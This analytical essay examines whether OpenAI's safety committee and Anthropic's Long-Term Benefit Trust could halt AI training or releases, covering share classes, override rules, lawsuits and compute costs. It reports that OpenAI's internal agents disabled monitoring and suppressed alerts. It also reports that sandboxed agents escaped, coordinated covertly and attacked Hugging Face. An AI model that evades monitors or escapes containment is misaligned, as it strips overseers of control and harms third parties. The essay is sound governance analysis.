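Even honest executives may not know enough to warn the committee. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally, which carry out tasks with little human direction, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the committee learns about problems from management, and management learns about them from monitors that the agents can switch off, the committee may not hear of an emergency until an outsider reports it.

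### Two delays and one missed emergency

The committee has used its power over releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice, that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than any clause in an agreement because it suggests that management has accepted the committee's authority in practice. But the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, or whether they happened before the 2025 agreements. The length matters because management can easily accept a week's delay that costs the company very little.

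The events of July 2026 tested something else. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of unreleased models in sandboxes, which are test environments meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assessment by Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that were supposed to be isolated began using an improvised message board |
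| 27 June | OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning weren't running on these tests, and the company took a week to discover that its own models were behind it.

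Halting releases would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee would have had to stop the testing, perhaps on 27 June or before the tests resumed on 7 July. To do that, it would have needed to know about the warning signs and have authority over unreleased models. It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation, which is sensible but happens after the damage.

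That summer, OpenAI paused part of its training and testing work as its next model, Astra, approached the critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This shows that the company can pause training when management agrees, but there is no public evidence that the committee ordered the pause or set the conditions for ending it.

OpenAI had also promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model became that capable, but had not done so when it classified Astra as critical. It released Astra in early September. The committee has the final word on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee presumably approved this one. It may have had good reasons, but neither the committee nor OpenAI seems to have explained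 them publicly.

Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was complying, or presumably complying, with most of the terms but might be breaking the one that requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues. It also thought the PBC might not be giving the nonprofit enough resources. The group has campaigned against the restructuring since 2025, so it isn't neutral, but its criticism is fairly measured and it praised the committee's two delays. Its more serious complaint is that outsiders can't verify most of the important terms because the documents are private.

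### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and the PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as the foreseeable result of using a flawed environment to test models that OpenAI knew were dangerous, and accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

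OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

The fines might be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, though it could count many more violations in the company's public statements. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and an order that OpenAI stop the practices. The order could matter most to a board that wants to halt development. If a judge prohibited certain tests until OpenAI had secured its sandboxes, the directors would have to stop those tests, and investors would have no reason to blame them for it.

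California sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims it could bring against a company that had never signed an agreement with it. The case therefore shows that the state is willing to confront OpenAI, but it may not settle what the 2025 terms mean. California filed the suit four months after the attack, and Bonta's office says that even with subpoenas it received little beyond public material and redacted messages. An attorney general can punish a failure to halt, or prevent the next one, but is unlikely to learn about a dangerous test quickly enough to stop it.

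### What a stock market listing could change

In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing but said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By July it was considering a listing in 2027. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights will continue unchanged after a listing, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that they will.

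Jesse Fried has predicted that a listing could bring a request to change the terms. If buyers of the shares think there is a 10% chance that the committee will order a halt that costs the company a fifth of its value, they will pay about 2% less, or $20 billion less at a valuation of $1 trillion. With a 26% stake, the Foundation would bear about $5 billion of that, so its directors would have a financial reason to weaken the committee that protects their mission.

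The bankers arranging the sale might propose that the committee can delay a release for no more than 30 days, or only with an outside expert's agreement. They probably wouldn't ask to abolish it. The nonprofit's board could refuse the change, and its duty to the mission suggests it should. If the board consented, California would have to decide whether to fight the change while OpenAI and its investors were waiting for a very large sum. The two attorneys general have less leverage now than in 2025, because the restructuring is complete and a listing doesn't obviously require their approval.

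If OpenAI went public without changing the terms, they could become somewhat stronger. People who bought shares after reading about the committee's powers would have little reason to complain when it used them. American companies also normally have to publish their most important contracts when they go public. If those included the agreement between the PBC and the nonprofit, outsiders could learn whether the committee can stop a training run.

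## What can Anthropic's board and trust halt today?

Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so it had no charitable assets for a state attorney general to protect and never had to make an agreement like OpenAI's with California. Its main safeguard is a private one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the trust in 2023.

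Anthropic's case for the trust began with externalities, the costs and benefits a transaction imposes on outsiders. Customers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer, but the public can't bargain over the risk of a catastrophe. PBC status allows directors to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a shareholder with different aims. It expected the trust to stay out of everyday decisions and focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed first.

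Anthropic's stock market listing left the trust in place but changed the distribution of votes. The company closed the offering of 1.127 billion shares, at $83 each, on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
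| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

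Class F stock is the main novelty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that it keeps 50.1% of the vote even when Anthropic issues more stock. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined in a general vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes favored a board candidate, 70% of Class F votes would too, and the public's choice would win.

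Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The filed exhibits show that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

If Anthropic's board delayed a launch by 90 days and the share price fell by a fifth, angry funds could do little to replace the directors. They have no vote on four of the seats, and the founders can outvote them on the other three. Anthropic warns Class A holders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter." At most listed companies, funds could campaign to replace the directors at the next annual meeting.

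Amazon and Google have even less voting power, although they are two of the largest outside shareholders. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in Class N shares. The seven suppliers and technology companies that bought stock alongside the public offering, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N shares. These shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but this doesn't raise the 49.9% limit.

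The founders' control can end, because the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that public shareholders will then control the general vote, but the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Investors would therefore need time to replace even the directors they elect. The trust's Class T share has no expiration date.

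### Does the trust have a working majority?

The trust can fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but it has not always done so. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum user loops (2026) found in early October that the trust had only three directors on the board: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred investors had chosen.

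If a board seat is empty, a vote on a halt could tie. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors wanted to withhold a model and the other three wanted to release it, Dario Amodei, who would probably have proposed the launch, would cast the deciding vote. His large shareholding alone would not disqualify him under Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute. The tie-break rule may have changed since, because loops expected the listing to bring another charter amendment.

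The trust can mostly solve this problem by filling its seats, but one of its four directors needs an approval that the other three don't, as both Sharma and Zinner note. Without that approval, the trust is back to three directors.

Even a full set of trust-elected directors might disagree with the trustees. The trust can elect and remove directors, but it does not vote on board decisions. If the directors allowed the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to notice, agree that the mistake was serious, find replacements and seat them, perhaps within the few weeks before launch.

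The trustees' backgrounds therefore matter. They choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, but they don't need its consent. In late October, four of the five positions were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
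- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

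Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." That seems fair, and it could make the trustees slow to overrule executives who know far more about the model. But they can hire or consult experts, and a halt requires more than technical knowledge. Running the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis may have prepared Bernanke better than a computer science degree would have for making urgent decisions under conflicting demands.

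### Who decides whether a model is safe enough?

Most decisions about a model never reach the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly denies in its S-1 that the trust has authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but in most cases it can do so only indirectly.

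Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Depending on the results, Anthropic may delay the release, limit who can use the model or withhold it from general use. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy gives this decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They decide whether the risk assessment in management's Risk Report and the resulting plans for development or deployment are adequate. Their decision covers halts to both training and release.

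Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Sharma says it helps oversee the safety and security of models, but he does not say it can halt a release by itself, a right that OpenAI's committee has.

In one case, the policy requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives' agreement. This applies when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other developers' models already creating much of the danger.

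Suppose Anthropic's researchers estimate that criminals with access to its new model would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and that rival models already give them a 1.8% chance. Management could argue that the release adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk. The argument may be correct, but every developer can make it by pointing to its rivals' models, and together they could keep releasing models that none of them would consider safe if each model were judged alone.

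In this case, the trust can block the model's release by refusing to approve the report, without winning a board vote or replacing any directors. But management writes the report and might avoid the rule by relying on a different argument. If executives claimed that new safeguards had cut the risk from 2% to 0.1%, they could approve the release without the trust. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement.

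This approval rule became more important when Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. The company argued that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace, and may lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Management could justify releasing a particular model in much the same way, by arguing that rivals have already released similar ones. The policy no longer rules out a release on those grounds, but the board and the trust must agree to it.

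Anthropic's reasoning for the change is plausible when rivals are only a few months behind, since a short pause by one company may do little to slow the field. It is less convincing as a reason to remove the promise altogether, because Anthropic could have kept a commitment to pause and required the trust to approve any exceptions. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants other measures to slow development to apply to the whole industry. A month later, however, Anthropic delayed its own next training run.

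### What happens if the chief executive refuses

Suppose the two executives approve a model, the Risk Report doesn't rely on the danger from rivals, and the trustees still think releasing the model would be reckless. The trustees can advise the directors to stop the release. If all four trust-elected directors agree, they can outvote the other three and order the chief executive to withhold the model. The same majority could stop a training run or withdraw a model that customers already use, since a Delaware board's general authority covers all three actions.

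If Dario Amodei refused, the board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he would keep much of his influence because the founders control the general vote that fills his board seat. Dismissing him also would not cancel the Class F share. Even if he left the founders' company too, it would still have six members, well above the minimum of three.

Management could also try to bypass the board by moving the model elsewhere, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's Israeli business. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter offered some protection by requiring the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, presumably so that the trust's directors could intervene. Notice gives the trustees time to act, but it helps only if their directors can win the vote that follows.

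### How the trust can be overruled

From the beginning, Anthropic gave stockholders a way to change the trust without the trustees' consent. In 2023 the company called this a "failsafe" and said it would require sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders, which would increase as the trust gained more power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the override protects stockholders from the trustees' actions. The threshold was to rise because the company would gain experience with the trust and because more powerful technology would require a firmer commitment.

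Neither account gave the percentages. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies, obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the relevant clause in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Shareholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in either of two ways:

- A specified proportion of the founders' voting common stock, at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and at least 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock all had to be in favor.
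- Alternatively, at least 85% of all the general votes had to be in favor, not counting the trust's own.

At least 75% of the directors also had to approve such an amendment. On a seven-member board this means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. Both clauses excluded non-voting preferred stock, which limited large corporate investors' influence on the result.

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description of rising supermajorities would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause. He suspected it might instead refer to the trust agreement, which the company had not yet published. The charter defines the powers of the Class T share, while the trust agreement governs the people who hold it. Shareholders who changed the agreement could therefore change who holds the share's powers without changing the powers themselves.

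By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed publicly with its S-1 later that month.

Since the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz. He gives no percentage in his list of takeaways, and the old figures are a poor guide to the new rule. The preferred stock in the first method is not among the five classes in the new structure. If the 85% requirement in the second method applied to today's general vote, the founders would have 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from Class A, or about 70% of its votes. Employees alone probably couldn't supply that many.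 His conclusion therefore suggests a different rule, perhaps one that counts the employees' Class E votes separately.

That would fit Anthropic's disclosure that Class E votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

### Would the employees protect a halt?

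The Class F share gives the founders a majority of the general vote, but according to Mowshowitz, they need the employees' votes to overrule the trust. If the trust's directors halted a model that the founders wanted to release, employees who agreed with the directors could refuse to support an override. OpenAI's employees had no such vote in November 2023 and could only threaten to leave.

The same power could end a halt. An Anthropic engineer with 50,000 Class A shares would hold $4.15 million of stock at the offering price. If a halt lowered the price by a fifth, she would lose $830,000 on paper. Voting to overrule the trust would be much easier for her than resigning, because she could keep her job rather than risk not finding another.

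Her situation is better than that of OpenAI's staff in two ways. Once she can sell her shares on the stock market, she won't depend on a single buyer who may withdraw during a crisis. And if a halt followed a failed safety test, she would have a reason she could evaluate, which OpenAI's directors never gave their staff. Being able to sell on the market should make employees somewhat more patient, but they will also see the cost of the halt in the share price every day.

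The founders have much more money at stake. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million shares are worth almost $20 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If a halt lowered the price by a fifth, each founder's stake would fall by about $4 billion, and the causes they support would lose roughly $3.2 billion of that. Like the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, the founders could oppose a halt because it would leave less money for charity.

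### Who can take the trust to court

Unlike an override, which changes the trust, enforcement makes the trustees follow its existing rules. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Because no member of the public can sue the trustees as a beneficiary, someone else needs the right to sue. In 2023 the trust's designers disclosed that stockholders would have that right if they had owned enough of the company for long enough, but did not say how much or how long.

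Sharma found in the filed trust agreement that an outside investor or group can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" continuously for at least a year, and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. The calculation leaves out any shares the trustees own and the founders' Class F share. The trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the Class F share can enforce the agreement separately.

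Enough shares to meet the 10% rule would cost roughly $90 billion at the offering price. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Subtracting the fund's shares and those of Amazon and Google leaves roughly 11 billion that might carry votes, and a tenth of those is about 1.1 billion. Someone who bought these shares in the offering would also have to wait until November 2027 to sue.

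By contrast, a shareholder needs only $2 million of stock to sue a listed PBC's directors under the balancing requirement. A small fund could therefore challenge Anthropic's directors over a reckless launch, but not the trustees who elected and kept them. Sharma likewise notes that the limits on enforcing the trust don't remove every other remedy shareholders have.

The 10% rule protects trustees against investors who want to punish them for supporting a halt, but it also protects trustees who do nothing. If the trustees stopped supervising the board, the people best placed to sue them would be the company's managers and founders, who might not object. A trustee who disagreed with the others might be the only person likely to hold them to their duties. Sharma mentions no public official with a right to intervene at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI has to deal with two attorneys general.

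The trustees can also agree to weaken their own powers. In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to come from agreements between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. This flexibility makes sense for what the company called an experiment, but a trustee tired of a dispute could accept a compromise that the public has no chance to contest.

### Is the trust powerless?

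Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust had any real power, because stockholders could change or abolish it and Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many of them would have to agree. He also didn't know what it meant for stockholders to "enforce" the trust. If a few large investors could dissolve it the first time it opposed them, its right to elect directors would give it little power. Reading the charter reassured him slightly because he found no hidden trap, but most of his concerns remained.

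Some of those concerns have since become less serious. Anthropic has published the trust agreement, the trust has had the right to elect a majority of directors since February 2026, and outside investors can't easily sue the trustees. Amazon and Google can't vote in general elections. The investors Stein-Perlman worried about now have much less formal power over the trust than he had reason to fear in 2024.

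Fried and Reiter argue that the override makes Anthropic's arrangement workable, noting that Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no comparable check on their guardians. A formal override offers a more orderly way to correct a serious mistake, such as a two-year halt based on a test that turned out to be wrong, than the fights at those two companies. Trustees who know they can be overridden may also explain themselves and look for allies before they act.

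However, this defense works best when the people who can overrule the guardians are separate from the managers the guardians supervise. Fried and Reiter were concerned with protecting investors, but on Mowshowitz's account, the new structure lets the founders and employees override the trust, and the founders include the chief executive and the president. If the trust stopped a launch, the executives who had decided on it could lead the campaign to overrule the trust. They may understand the model better than a pension fund would, but they would be judging an objection to their own decision.

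Anthropic's structure therefore protects a halt much better when the founders want it than when they oppose it. If the founders want to stop, the chief executive can give the order himself, and public shareholders can't replace the board to reverse it. Even if the trust's directors wanted to resume development, the founders could ask employees to help overrule the trust. The training delay in November 2026 was a halt that the founders supported. A halt that the founders oppose depends on the trust filling its seats, its directors staying united and the employees not siding with the founders.

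The trust still has some power, because an override takes time to organize and the trust's directors could keep a model off the market in the meantime. The founders would also have to explain to customers, regulators and their own staff why they were dismantling a safeguard they had advertised for years. They might well accept a 90-day delay instead, but with a halt of a year or more, they would have much more to gain from an override and plenty of time to arrange one.

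The trust's influence also depends on whether the trustees are willing to use their powers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. There is no public sign that the trust has refused to approve a Risk Report or removed a director over a model, but Anthropic's managers may never have given it a good reason to. The trustees could make their power easier to judge by publishing, with reasons, each decision to approve or reject a report that relies on the danger from rivals.

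## Can a company with fixed computing bills afford to stop?

When Microsoft, OpenAI's main computing supplier, first invested in 2019, it received a license only to technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. That decision could have cost Microsoft a great deal of money, because Microsoft would have had no right to the AGI system.

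In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test for AGI to their agreement. The Information later reported that the test defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it has very little to do with how dangerous a system is.

The AGI clause could have made some halts easier, because Microsoft had less reason to press for the release of a model it couldn't sell. It didn't help the directors in November 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, because nobody would have believed that OpenAI's models had reached AGI. The clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, since it could then sell the new system without sharing it with Microsoft. A board could use the clause this way without halting anything.

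Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the clause during the October 2025 restructuring. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. Confirmation would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, but in April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would continue until 2030, up to a total limit, whatever OpenAI's technology achieved. They also made Microsoft's license non-exclusive.

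A developer that wants a similar lever today should probably tie it to a halt rather than to AGI. Its license to a cloud partner could exclude any model the board has ordered the company to withhold, which would prevent a workaround like Unilever's.

In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. The board lost most of its right against Microsoft in the same deal that gave Microsoft a very large claim on the company.

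### What Anthropic has promised to pay

OpenAI has not published the terms on which it could reduce that commitment. Anthropic has disclosed much more about its contracts, because it had to describe them when it sold shares to the public. It has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

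The firmest part of Anthropic's computing bills is the minimum spending it has promised to three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. These are take-or-pay commitments, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft hasn't yet delivered.

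According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of other commitments relates to agreements that can already be terminated, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a building. But only about $4.3 billion of this falls due before October 2027, so even if all these commitments fell away, the company's bills would hardly shrink during a halt in the next few months.

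Several suppliers also finance Anthropic, on conditions that a halt might affect.

| Agreement | Main terms | What a halt would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft capacity | At least $276.2 billion, used or not | No penalty, but no relief from the bills |
| SpaceX capacity | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with a 90-day exit from early 2027 | The full price until the notice period ends |
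| Google's remaining funding | Up to $10 billion, partly dependent on revenue targets | Later funding if sales fall too far |
| Amazon's remaining funding | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones | Later funding if Anthropic postpones taking capacity |
| AMD's remaining funding | Up to $2.5 billion, tied to the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips | Later funding if Anthropic postpones deploying them |
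| Broadcom's notes | Up to $42 billion of credit for chip rent, normally at 9% interest | Nothing directly, but interest on any rent Anthropic defers |

None of these terms, as reported, makes a halt a breach, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements before publishing them. Rijo notes that the missing details include Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money, so outsiders can't tell how far sales would have to fall before Google could hold back its funding.

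The targets cover revenue over the previous 12 months, and Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them. A training halt would not reduce current sales, so it probably would not affect Google's funding for some time. Withdrawing every model for 90 days would remove about a quarter of a year's revenue, which could easily affect it. Google has less leverage than it did before the listing, though. It paid about $10 billion for shares alongside the public offering, and Zinner explains that this halved the $20 billion Anthropic could otherwise have requested later.

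The chipmaker AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic deployed AMD's chips. It paid half of that at the listing, without waiting for the deployment milestones. If the board halted a large training run, Anthropic might have no immediate use for new AMD chips, and postponing their deployment would delay the other half of the investment. The amount is small for Anthropic, but the condition rewards the company for adding computing power when its directors might want to slow down.

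Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, can each leave their agreements on 90 days' notice. They can first give notice in January 2027 under one agreement and in March 2027 under the other. Suppose Anthropic's board orders a 90-day halt in April 2027 and gives notice on both agreements the same day. Anthropic would pay SpaceX roughly $9.3 billion during the halt and lose the capacity just as it was ready to resume. The exit right saves money only if directors expect a longer halt or want to shrink the company's computing anyway.

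Anthropic's chip lease with Broadcom might help a halted company, because Anthropic can pay the rent by issuing notes to Broadcom, keeping the chips and owing the money later. Interest compounds quarterly, so if Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest, which would raise the debt to about $1.47 billion. The notes can cover only this rent, so Anthropic would have to pay salaries and Google's bill some other way.

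Take-or-pay terms do at least give suppliers less reason to fight a training halt, since Anthropic has to pay them either way.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker promises. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many can leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than two months of sales at the pace it reached that summer. Its income can therefore fall much faster than it can cut its bills.

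### What 90 days would cost

Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November. The total is about $248.9 billion, excluding any money it earned or spent in between and another $14.8 billion it could borrow.

Three more figures are needed for a 90-day estimate:

- **Revenue:** Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $16.6 billion over 90 days.
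- **Commitments:** If the $70.7 billion due within a year falls evenly, 90 days' worth is about $17.4 billion.
- **Other costs:** Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports, so its total costs were about $17.5 billion. Subtracting $9.9 billion for computing and $2.0 billion of charges that used no cash leaves $5.7 billion, or roughly $5.5 billion over 90 days.

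The company would therefore pay out about $22.9 billion in 90 days. The estimate is based on the assumption that Anthropic's sales would continue at the third-quarter rate during a training halt, fall by a fifth if the board withheld a finished model and customers left for something better, and stop during a full withdrawal.

| Type of halt | Revenue over 90 days | Cash used over 90 days | How long the cash would last if the halt continued |
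|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | $16.6 billion | $6.3 billion | About four years |
| Withheld release | $13.3 billion | $9.6 billion | Nearly three and a half years |
| Withdrawal of every model | Nothing | $22.9 billion | About two years |

The last column accounts for larger bills later, since the commitments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. It excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google chips between 2028 and 2031. Including them would shorten the longer estimates. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic cancels nothing and raises no more money.

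Anthropic could survive any kind of 90-day halt. Even a full withdrawal would use about 9% of its cash, while the hypothetical developer with $400 million in cash ran out around day 80. But Anthropic is unusually well prepared because it has just completed a record share sale. The same calculation could give a much worse result two years earlier or two years from now.

The training halt in the table uses $6.3 billion, the same amount Anthropic would use without a halt if its sales stopped growing. The halt therefore adds no cost over the first 90 days, and it might even save money. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter at prices well above those in its long contracts, and it could buy less of this if it could use idle training chips to serve customers.

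The main cost of a training halt is delayed revenue growth in later quarters. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If it would otherwise have kept growing by that amount every quarter, a halt that delayed all that growth by three months would reduce revenue by $5.4 billion in each later quarter, or almost $22 billion over a year. That exceeds the $16.6 billion of sales lost in a 90-day withdrawal, although a withdrawal would also drive some customers away for good.

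This is probably too pessimistic, because much of the growth comes from customers using existing models more. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company has told investors that it would fall behind its rivals if it didn't do this. A long training halt would interrupt the plan that is supposed to pay for the computing. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

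Withholding a release may also reduce sales by less than the assumed fifth. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' in the third quarter, but the company's revenue still rose 47%. Growth was slower than before, which suggests that customers respond to quality, but they didn't leave in large numbers.

The withdrawal that the government ordered in June 2026 also offers some evidence. It lasted twenty days (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), and Anthropic's revenue still grew by $6.8 billion that quarter, more than in the next one. But customers could keep using its older models, and they knew the company had not chosen to stop. A full, voluntary withdrawal would test their patience much more.

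### The training delays of 2026

Anthropic has twice disclosed a delay to its training, and it isn't clear whether both disclosures concern the same delay. In its prospectus, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) covered this on the day the shares began trading. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) had reported a delay on 26 October, based on the first public filing.

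Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying it ran "from November to January."

A delay that began in November could not have lasted a month by 26 October. Anthropic may have decided in October to postpone its next run and told investors how long it expected to wait, or it may have delayed an earlier run as well. Both disclosures cite concern about theft, which makes a single delay plausible, but the prospectus doesn't mention alignment, Amodei's other reason, and neither disclosure seems to refer to the other. If there was only one delay, people who bought shares in November had already had a chance to read about it, so Amodei's announcement was less new than it seemed.

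Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" on the delay, without naming the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no public sign that either ordered it. He also said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the people who decided to start the delay will also decide when it ends.

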